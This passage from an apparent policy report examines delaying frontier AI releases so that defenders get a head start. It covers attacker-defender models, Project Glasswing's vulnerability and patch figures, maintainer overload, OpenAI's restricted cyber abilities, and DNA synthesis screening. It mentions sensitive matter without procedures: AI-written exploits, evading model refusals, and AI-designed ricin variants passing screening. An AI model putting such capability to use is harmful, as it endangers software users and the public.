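Landolt and colleagues attribute the result to the defender having more steps to complete. Their own estimates suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because with the two oldest models the defender would on average ship a patch before the attacker was ready. With newer models the attacker is ready first, because the attacker's skills improve more than the defender's. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing an exploit rises from 14% to 26%, while the chance of writing a patch rises from 24% to 31%. If a future model improved patching and testing more than exploit writing, equal access might help the defender. In their sensitivity analysis,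 the defender's speed at writing and testing patches had the largest effect on welfare.

### What early access changes

Giving defenders access first reduces harm because only they get faster. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, welfare improves from −13.22 to −9.47 and attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.26.

A laboratory that intends to release its model can maintain this gap only temporarily, and each week of delay brings some loss. For two flaws, Landolt and colleagues find that the best window lasts 24 one-week rounds, or 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, it improves welfare by 3.48 and reduces the frequency of attacks to 0.27, which is most of what a gap lasting the whole game would achieve. They count each week of delay as a loss of 0.05, so the full window loses 1.2 and the net gain is about 2.3.

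They also tested how much this conclusion depends on the estimated chances of success. For each step from one AI model to the next, they drew 150 random sets of chances from the range of the estimates and solved the game again with a single flaw.

| New model (and the one before it) | Draws in which early access was best | Median best window in weeks | Average reduction in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
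| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 | 41% |
| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 | 23% |

Early access was the best choice in 80 to 95% of draws, but the best window for Mythos Preview doubled from 12 weeks with one flaw to 24 with two. Real programs have far more flaws, but Landolt and colleagues model at most three because the calculation becomes too large. They say their model identifies a good strategy rather than a precise duration.

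An embargo never helps in this game because it leaves both sides with Opus 4.6. The defender gains no lead, and the laboratory bears the cost of a 48-week delay. This is partly because Landolt and colleagues assume that the defender can get ahead only by having better AI than the attacker, and that the laboratory cannot withhold the model from everyone for some months and then release it.

Many of the preparations that Toner recommends, such as stockpiling protective equipment, don't need the new model and can go on while it is withheld. In the earlier illustration, *f* can therefore be well above zero even if no defender has access. The result against embargoes applies mainly to work that a better AI model would speed up, such as finding and patching flaws.

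### How far to trust the result

Landolt and colleagues estimated capability by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. In each role, the model read benchmark results and developers' reports, then estimated the chance that a step would succeed in a week. Nobody has measured these chances in real security teams. The random draws capture disagreement among the five roles, but because one model played them all, the draws would miss any error the roles share. The 80 to 95% figure is therefore not the probability that early access is right.

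Landolt and colleagues also had to choose the cost of delay, because they could find no public data on it. They tried a range of values and selected 0.05, at which the best window in an artificial example is neither zero nor the whole game. At that value, a week of delay counts a twentieth as much as a week of attack on unpatched computers. In the earlier illustration, a month of delay counts two fifths as much as a month of unprotected harm, a relative weight eight times as high. For Mythos Preview, early access remained worthwhile at every cost they examined, but its best length varied with the cost.

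Two other simplifications affect the amount of harm in the game. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can, and the attacker wants only to cause as much damage as possible. Landolt and colleagues argue that the first assumption makes the defender too strong and the second makes the harm too large, but that neither creates the benefit of early access.

The absence of rival laboratories is a more serious limitation. The attacker in this game stays a generation behind until the window closes, because it can't steal the new model, get it from a careless partner or download a competitor's equivalent. If it could do any of these in week five of a 24-week window, the remaining 19 weeks would provide much less protection than the game implies.

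### When attackers have a substitute

Commey builds his model around a possibility that Landolt and colleagues leave out, which is that restricting an AI model delays only those who lack a substitute. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, train its own model on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a model released abroad. The volunteers who maintain a widely used program often can't do any of these things. A restriction aimed at state agencies and criminals may therefore delay the volunteers for longer.

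Commey assumes each group obtains a substitute at a constant yearly rate. In his baseline, the rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who wait about 13 months on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 17. After a year of restriction, an adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it then would add more to the defender's expected capability than to the adversary's, because the defender is more likely to lack a substitute.

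Publication also gives almost all of a model's capability to what Commey calls opportunistic adversaries, people who would misuse a model that anyone can download but would never go to the trouble of finding a substitute. And defenders aren't always slower than adversaries to find substitutes. In one of Commey's examples they are much faster, and release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversary as to the defender.

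In the extreme case, a hostile state already has an equivalent model, so restricting release doesn't change that state's capability but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey concludes that restriction can be justified only if the misuse by others that it prevents, and the permanent losses it avoids, outweigh the defensive work lost.

### The chance of deploying in time

Defender-first access creates a head start only if the chosen defenders put their protection into use before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of this as

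$$P = \frac{m}{m+s}\left(1 - e^{-(m+s)T}\right)$$

Here *m* is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy their protection, *s* is the yearly rate at which adversaries obtain a substitute, and *T* is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders would succeed first if there were no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side has succeeded by the end of the window.

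At Commey's baseline, *m* is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average, and *s* is 0.95. With a one-year window, the defenders' chance is 0.725 × 0.968, or about 0.70. In his unfavourable example, *m* is 0.5 and *s* is 4, so defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months. With the same one-year window, the defenders' chance falls to about 0.11.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to a substitute | 3-month window | 6-month window | 1-year window | No time limit |
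|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 5 months | 3 months | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 years | 13 months | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 2 years | 3 months | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A longer window helps much less than faster deployment. In the last row, extending the three-month window indefinitely raises the chance from 0.08 to 0.11. Keeping the window at three months but cutting the defenders' deployment time from two years to five months raises the chance to 0.31. A developer with money for a defender-first programme would probably do better to spend it on engineers to install protection than on a longer delay.

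Commey's baseline may underestimate how quickly attackers can find a substitute for the delayed model. He cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models match the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For attackers able to run these open models, that lag would put *s* nearer 2 and lower the one-year chance to about 0.55. Commey doesn't treat the lag as an estimate of *s*, because an attacker might find a substitute sooner by stealing one, or later if the open model is too expensive to run.

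The formula overestimates the chance that a window of only a few weeks will succeed. It assumes that defenders who are still working are as likely to finish in the first week as in any later one, but some steps in real protection take a minimum amount of time. In the race between patch and exploit, for example, installation alone takes nine weeks. The formula also treats deployment as a single event, although some organisations install a defence long before others.

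### Which release policy comes out best

Besides the effect of a head start, Commey's full model includes the benefits of access, casual misuse and the permanent loss of control that comes with publishing weights. He uses it to compare four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open release, immediate release of open weights with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions.

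In the baseline case, the defender-first policy scores −1.067 on an arbitrary welfare scale, slightly better than the −1.112 for immediate release with safeguards. The best head start under this policy is 1.72 years, but Commey considered none longer than two years and warns readers not to take the result as a recommendation.

He then varied thirteen inputs together, across 2,048 combinations, and recorded which policy produced the highest welfare in each. He repeated this with wider input ranges.

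| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then open release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares aren't probabilities, as Commey stresses. They count combinations he chose to examine, and nothing shows that those combinations are equally likely in the real world. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of cases, so the choice of ranges alone can quadruple its share. Many wins were also close. In 118 of the 642 combinations that favoured the defender-first window, its lead over the next policy was less than 0.01.

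The ranking of policies depends on several inputs. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. That share fell from 25.3% when adversaries' switch to substitutes was in the slowest quarter to 12.9% when it was in the fastest, and from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wider release increased. The best policy may therefore depend at least as much on how useful the model is, and on how many casual users would abuse it, as on whether defenders get a head start.

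### Common results and missing measurements

In all of these models, a delay reduces harm only if defenders do more with it than attackers do, and each extra month adds less protection than the last. In the models that include substitutes, a delay of a given length also helps less when substitutes appear faster. Landolt et al. and Commey both find circumstances in which giving selected defenders early access to an AI model is better than releasing it to everyone at once.

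The two analyses differ on whether a laboratory should ever keep a model restricted. Landolt and colleagues find no use for an embargo, but the only attacker they consider is an expert who already has a good AI model. In Commey's analysis, keeping a model behind a hosted service can be best because it also stops large numbers of casual abusers, who have no other source. Controlled access also lets some people use the model, so fewer of its benefits are lost than if it were withheld from everyone.

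None of this can tell a developer how many months to wait, because nobody has measured the main inputs. Commey lists six:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to obtain an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different kinds of defenders need, and what it costs them;
- how long defenders take to get from access to protection that works and is in use;
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
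- how much extra defensive work wider participation would produce, and whether a given capability is more productive in attack or in defence;
- how often hosted services refuse legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

The earlier illustration also requires a number, *f*, for the pace of defence before a release relative to its pace afterwards. To measure *f*, researchers would have to observe both periods and separate the effect of the release from everything else that changed.

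The closest thing to a measurement concerns the third item on Commey's list. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 firms in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, with Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, adding about 36 per firm each month. Mosk found no sign that vendors took longer to fix the flaws reported to them.

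Mosk's data can't show whether the early access prevented attacks. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of these firms' flaws per month within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. These counts rule out a doubling of attacks but are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. Landolt and colleagues predict a fall of about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27, which is too small for these data to confirm or refute.

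There are also signs of the backlog Faghani describes. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap suggests that repair may limit how fast defence can proceed, even though the flaws that do get fixed are fixed quickly. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes, so it is unclear how many are protected.

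## Software: finding, fixing and installing patches before release

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of delaying a model's release to allow time for preparation. It began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The partners included Microsoft, Google, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the aim as securing the world's most critical software "before increasingly capable AI models can be turned against it".

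Software suits this kind of delay better than most fields. The withheld model can help find and fix flaws, and once users have installed a patch, an attacker who later gets an equally good model gains nothing by finding the same flaw.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It also predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse. By then, the first partners had had access to Mythos Preview for nine weeks, and the new partners for at most one week.

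During Glasswing, partners used the delay to repair software while Anthropic worked on safeguards for its models. In May, Anthropic said it would offer models of this class to everyone once it had developed much stronger safeguards. It did not make release conditional on the state of the repairs.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed update

Outsiders can follow only part of the project. Besides giving partners access, Anthropic scans open-source programs itself. Anyone may read and reuse their code, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic publishes counts for this work on a dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the dashboard doesn't include flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

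A flaw in an open-source program passes through six stages:

1. **Candidate.** Claude reports a crash or a suspected flaw. Anthropic counts every distinct one before anyone has checked it.
2. **Validation.** One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report.
3. **Report.** The program's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, receive the report. Some maintainers ask for unchecked reports, which skip validation.
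4. **Fix.** The maintainers work out a repair and test it.
5. **Shipped update.** They release a version that contains the repair.
6. **Installation.** The people and companies who run the program install the new version.

The counts below come from the May progress report, the 2 November version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list message that preserves the dashboard's May wording.

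| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people had reviewed | 1,752 (only those Claude rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without validation (included in the row above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Fixes that maintainers had released | 97 | 629 |
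| Fixes that users had installed | unknown | unknown |

In May, 7% of candidates had reached maintainers, and 6% of those reports had led to a released fix. By November, the shares had risen to 13% and 12%. Over that period, Anthropic sent out roughly 150 reports a week, while maintainers released about 23 fixes a week. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to release fixes for all the outstanding reports, although many will not need one.

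Most of the 629 fixes probably came after Fable 5's public release on 9 June. Maintainers had released 97 of them by 22 May, and at the average pace they would have released only about 60 more before 9 June.

In May, Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before details become public, Anthropic was probably missing some fixes released without an announcement, and Mythos Preview was adding to the load on an already overloaded system. Timing was a reasonable explanation then, but it can't explain the November figures, because every report from before 22 May was by then more than five months old. Even if all 629 fixes had gone to those 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known fix. Some of the reports were duplicates or mistakes, but the figures fit an overloaded system better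 than a short delay.

### Why the published percentages disagree

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts far fewer fixes. His report *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (9 November 2026) puts the number at 217, based on Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, of which Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Of the remaining 5,276 entries, Anthropic had labelled 217 "fixed", had reported 4,866 to maintainers without marking them as fixed, and had not yet reported 193.

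Press accounts then mixed up the totals. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) described the 5,276 as validated, real and unique flaws, and said maintainers had received "almost 13% (4866)" of them. But 4,866 is 92% of 5,276, and 13% of the 37,966 candidates. Nobody has validated all 5,276 either, because the ledger includes the reports that Anthropic sent out unchecked. The magazine also said that under 0.5% of all findings had been fixed, but 217 out of 37,966 is 0.57%.

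| Calculation | Share |
|---|---|
| Ledger entries marked fixed ÷ all candidates (217 ÷ 37,966) | 0.6% |
| Ledger entries marked fixed ÷ unique ledger entries (217 ÷ 5,276) | 4.1% |
| Released fixes ÷ all candidates (629 ÷ 37,966) | 1.7% |
| Released fixes ÷ reports sent (629 ÷ 5,087) | 12.4% |

The last row is the best guide to how maintainers are coping, since they can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic's figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick notes that only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger, so Garrity's count understates the repair rate.

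The trend also depends on which fixes are counted. Garrity writes that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes. Over the same period, the dashboard's wider count of released fixes rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) quoted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Maintainers released between 20 and 26 fixes a week both before and after September, but this did not keep up with the growing number of reports.

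Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2% needs similar care. It is the share of reviewed candidates that the outside firms confirmed as real, and they had reviewed only 17% of all candidates, giving priority to the serious ones. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate also includes real flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity asks how the rate can rise while duplicates pile up. It can because duplicates count as true positives, which also means that the rate doesn't measure how much useful repair work Claude has made possible.

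### Faster repairs inside companies

The results look much better where the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May report. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla could write the fixes itself and send them to users in its next version, which most users' browsers install automatically. All this happened before the public release of Fable 5, so the delay worked for Firefox as its supporters hope.

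Other partners also reported large numbers. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Anthropic did not say how many of their 10,000 or more serious flaws the partners had fixed in total. It says it will publish more once users have widely installed the patches, because details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. That is a sound reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders must take the project's largest successes mostly on trust.

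Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, fixed 80 flaws in its November 2025 update (Ullrich, 2025, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for November 2025*) and 418 in its August 2026 update (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*). These are single months, and neither source attributes the fixes to Glasswing, so Microsoft may have found many of the flaws with other tools. Still, the increase shows that a large company can release several times as many fixes in a month as it used to, which agrees with Mosk's finding that vendors in the project disclosed more flaws without taking longer to fix them.

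Companies can patch software this quickly without a withheld model. In late spring, Anthropic launched Claude Security for its business customers, a tool that used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to scan their code and propose repairs. Customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks, while open-source maintainers had fixed 97 after several months of scanning with Mythos Preview. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because the flaws patched by customers may have been less serious. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. If that is right, a developer planning a delay should focus more on who will have to repair the flaws than on how many its model can find.

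### Checking what the model found

The first hold-up was human validation, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step. For each candidate flaw, someone has to reproduce it, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report. In early October the company said it had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Some confirmed flaws were still unreported because nobody had the capacity to report them.

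Anthropic could save time by sending everything straight to maintainers, but the maintainers would then have to do the checking. It also can't rely on Claude to pick out the urgent cases. Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, so a maintainer who trusted its ratings would treat nearly every report as urgent. The maintainers had rated only 51.3% that highly, and the outside firms' ratings were closer to the maintainers'. Of the 1,752 candidates that Claude had rated high or critical by May, the reviewers confirmed 62% at that level.

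Duplicates also take up time. The number in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it matches another of its own findings, so the rise mainly shows that Claude had found the same flaws repeatedly and that Anthropic was slow to notice. Garrity attributes the rise to delay, since the longer a finding sits in a queue, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix the flaw first. This does happen on a smaller scale. In September he found 18 published cases in which maintainers had already patched the flaw when Anthropic's report arrived.

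### The load on maintainers

Volunteer maintainers were struggling before Glasswing started. Daniel Stenberg founded and leads curl, which much other software uses to transfer data over the internet. In January 2026 he stopped paying rewards for security reports because he was getting too many worthless ones that people had produced with AI. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the main problem then became the number of reports rather than their poor quality. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation dates this shift to the spring of 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview and OpenAI followed with its own programmes for security researchers. Maintainers may need hours to check a plausible report, compared with a minute to delete a nonsensical one.

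In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said that the private security mailing list for the Linux kernel had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's web traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month, but by August it was getting roughly 70.

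Much of this work had nothing to do with Glasswing, because people using publicly available models were sending reports to the same maintainers. This limits what a delay can achieve. Anthropic could keep attackers from using Mythos Preview by withholding it, but it couldn't reserve the maintainers' time for the flaws its partners found. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. A serious flaw found with Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

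The curl project has received both the best and the worst of Anthropic's reports. In May, a scan with Mythos Preview listed five flaws as confirmed. After hours of checking, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and found that another was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

In September an Anthropic researcher reported a far more serious vulnerability. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and other blog posts, Stenberg calls it one of the worst in curl in a long time, though he thinks an attack would rarely have succeeded in practice. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. They chose not to release sooner because a rushed fix could have introduced new mistakes. So even with an excellent report and a competent, willing team, the update took weeks to release.

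Stenberg describes curl's main maintainers as strained and overloaded. Because of the flood of reports, they have asked people since 26 October to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and repair them. He admits that without private reporting, attackers get slightly longer to exploit such a flaw before users receive the fix, and says the team saw no way to avoid this.

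On 5 November Anthropic sent curl 45 more reports at once, at the project's own request. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Garrity's report gives an earlier, incomplete version of this count, in which curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The full figures support a milder criticism. Claude had found real problems in 41 of 45 cases, and Stenberg considers the reports high-quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Eleven of the 45 cases still needed work when he wrote. He welcomes the help but thinks it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings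 stay this trivial.

OpenSSL has had a better experience. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called early AI reports "appalling" but said Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports that let an engineer verify the problem immediately. The two projects' experiences are compatible, because a report that takes minutes to verify may be worth having even if the flaw is minor, but 45 of them arriving in one morning can still occupy a small team for weeks.

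### Getting updates installed

A released fix protects nobody until people install it. Anthropic says this on its dashboard but doesn't measure how many people have installed each fix. For most open-source programs, nobody could measure this, because users don't register with anyone.

Gunnar Hellekson, who runs Red Hat's main Linux product, estimates that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). If so, maintainers had to release a fix by about the end of April, only three weeks after Glasswing began, for a typical large company to have installed it by 9 June. His estimate is shorter than the 63 days that Landolt and colleagues assumed in their model of attackers and defenders.

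Installation can take much longer when a program is built into another product. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly imitate a bank's website. The maintainers of wolfSSL have fixed the flaw, but device owners get the fix only after the manufacturer includes it in an update, and some manufacturers no longer update their older products.

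Anthropic's advice to companies takes these delays into account. Besides faster testing and installation, it recommends safer default network settings, two-factor authentication and thorough activity logs. These measures make attacks harder to carry out or easier to detect, even when a patch is late. None of them requires Mythos Preview, so companies could have adopted them before April.

### Whether other models find the same flaws

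Glasswing gave defenders a head start only to the extent that attackers had no substitute for Mythos Preview. In his blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds software flaws better than other models. He regards the launch as a public relations success and says journalists repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He also finds something "fishy" in the May figures, because so few of the flaws had been patched, and objects that Anthropic is asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

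Stenberg reached a similar view after the scan of curl in May. flyingpenguin's *cURL Toe to Toe With Mythos* quotes him as seeing "no evidence" that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But curl may be a poor place to look for a difference between models, because volunteers have examined it unusually thoroughly for almost thirty years. Stenberg also wrote this four months before Anthropic reported the serious flaw.

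Anthropic's evidence for an advantage comes from several sources. Mozilla's count of flaws found in Firefox rose more than tenfold from one Claude model to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. The security company XBOW called Mythos Preview a "significant step up over all existing models" on its own test. The last two results concern carrying out attacks more than finding flaws, and Mozilla's comparison involves two different versions of Firefox. To settle the dispute, someone would have to give several models the same code, tools and computing budget, then have maintainers judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.

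The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic accepts that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, but claims that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. If so, attackers could already find the easier flaws with those models. The delay then mainly protected people against the flaws that are hardest to find and against attackers who couldn't have exploited a flaw on their own. The easier flaws were still worth repairing because attackers could find them, but defenders could have started on them with public models.

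Anthropic replies to the demand for details that publishing unpatched flaws would endanger users. As a partial check, it instead publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description, for each finding it has reported or plans to report (about a fifth of all candidates). When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't been altered and that Anthropic had made the finding by the date it published the hash. The check doesn't establish that the flaw was serious or that another model would have missed it.

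Garrity's main complaint is that the project's results don't match the alarm with which Anthropic launched it. He has traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic. That is about 0.5% of the entries published so far this year, and attackers are known to have used only two of the 442. In August he told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of published flaws had risen steeply, while the number that attackers exploit had not grown from the year before.

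The small number of exploited flaws, like the lack of visible misuse of GPT-2, could mean either that the precautions worked or that the danger was small. The 442 entries also leave out flaws that partners fixed without announcing them. Garrity's figures are good evidence that predictions of an immediate wave of attacks were wrong, but they can't show whether the head start prevented any attacks.

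### Attempts to speed up repairs

Governments and companies have responded mostly by setting up clearinghouses, central bodies that collect reports of flaws, remove duplicates and arrange repairs. In July the US government announced one called Gold Eagle, for open-source software and for American companies that run critical infrastructure. The White House promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". The Treasury, the Department of Defense and the national cybersecurity agency CISA are due to take part.

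Private programmes had started earlier. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced a service called Lightwell in May, with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. Many companies run an old version of a program because a newer one might break their systems, so they can't just install the maintainers' latest release. Through Lightwell, Red Hat's engineers adapt the patch to the version the customer uses, then build and sign the result. In its first months the service was open only to founding partners, most of them large banks.

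The Linux Foundation's Akrites, announced at the end of June, is meant to help maintainers. The plan includes a shared team that can respond to flaws in projects with too few people, and a standard procedure for handling reports. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models produce many of the reports, are both partners, so they will at least be working with the people who receive them.

A third programme, Athena, run by the security company Chainguard, reported the largest numbers. Members pool flaws they have found using restricted models. Chainguard repairs them privately and gives members the repaired software before the flaws become public. By early July Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, Chainguard's chief executive said. He did not say how many of them Chainguard had fixed or how many members had installed the repairs. The arrangement protects large companies before the general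 public, and may leave everyone else exposed for longer if work on the private versions takes priority.

Anthropic has put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, TNW (2026) reported in August. The grants are for patching flaws, automating repairs and redesigning software so that whole classes of flaw can't occur. Anthropic's other main response is OSS Scanner, the free service, launched on 8 October, that sent curl its batch of 45. The scanner avoids the wait for human validation by sending reports "without human review or triage", in Anthropic's words, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. Projects had submitted 116 applications by the time of the announcement, according to Infobae.

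Before the launch, outside testers checked 97 findings from 48 projects that the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged that 85 qualified for a normal security report, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was invalid. Curl's maintainers accepted only 11% of their batch as vulnerabilities. That lower rate is less surprising given that Claude had rated all but one of those reports as low severity, and that the maintainers judged the reports themselves. The scanner may therefore be reliable about serious flaws and still overwhelm a well-maintained project with minor ones. Anthropic says the scanner is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more. Those teams need help least, and projects without spare volunteers still have to wait for validated reports.

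None of these programmes has visibly sped up the repair of the flaws that Anthropic reports. Most were announced between May and August, but about as many fixes were released each week in the autumn as in the summer. It may be too early to expect a change, and the dashboard would miss repairs that Athena or Lightwell deliver privately to their members. A better measure would be the time from report to installation, for members and non-members.

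### GPT-6 Astra and restricted cyber skills

OpenAI has tried to preserve defenders' head start after a public release. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. OpenAI then released a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, gave only a small group of testers access to the full abilities, and said it would widen that access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

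With this arrangement, most customers don't have to wait for defenders to finish. OpenAI can sell the model for writing, research and ordinary programming. It loses much less than it would by withholding the whole model, so it can restrict the cyber skills for longer. But if attackers find a way around the refusals, defenders' head start ends at once. The refusals can also hinder defenders outside the programme, such as a volunteer who needs to show that a suspected flaw is real before other maintainers will spend time on it.

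Daybreak also adds to the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed. Athena's members already use it alongside Glasswing to find flaws in open-source code, and many of those flaws are reported to the same maintainers. Giving more defenders access will produce more reports. If OpenAI wants the restriction to leave more systems protected, it would have to pay for repairs as well as searches.

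## DNA synthesis screening

Several hundred companies that make DNA to order can provide part of the defence against the misuse of biology, whereas a software patch has to reach millions of computers before it protects everyone. A researcher sends one of these companies a DNA sequence and receives the molecule by post. Screening is the check the company makes before it fills the order.

The check has two parts, which *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* calls sequence screening and legitimacy screening. The company compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens. If part of it matches, the company asks who the customer is and why they want it, since vaccine developers and other legitimate researchers often need such sequences. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes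 the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group that five companies founded in 2009. Under it, software looks for matches, and a human expert then accepts the order, asks for further checks on the customer or rejects it. Members keep their screening results for at least eight years.

Someone who uses an AI model to plan a biological attack still needs physical material to carry it out. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by Microsoft researchers and others, therefore calls synthesis "a key choke point". Screening orders works the same way whether the customer's plan came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook, so it still protects people after a model is released. Companies can strengthen it while the model is being withheld.

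Specialists disagree about how much protection screening gives. Epstein and colleagues describe one camp that considers screening requirements largely performative, because research laboratories already work under oversight. Another camp fears that AI will let a malicious person engineer a pandemic, and wants advanced screening everywhere. A middle group values screening mainly as a standard of care that shields the industry from liability. Sceptics also point out that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen, and that making one takes laboratory skill that nobody can learn from text alone. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. This weakens the argument about skill, although answering such questions is still easier than doing the work.

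### A weakness repaired in private

In October 2023 three scientists found that AI could weaken screening. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker were preparing for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington. They used AI to produce alternative versions of the toxin ricin and submitted the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies. Nearly all the sequences passed the companies' screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

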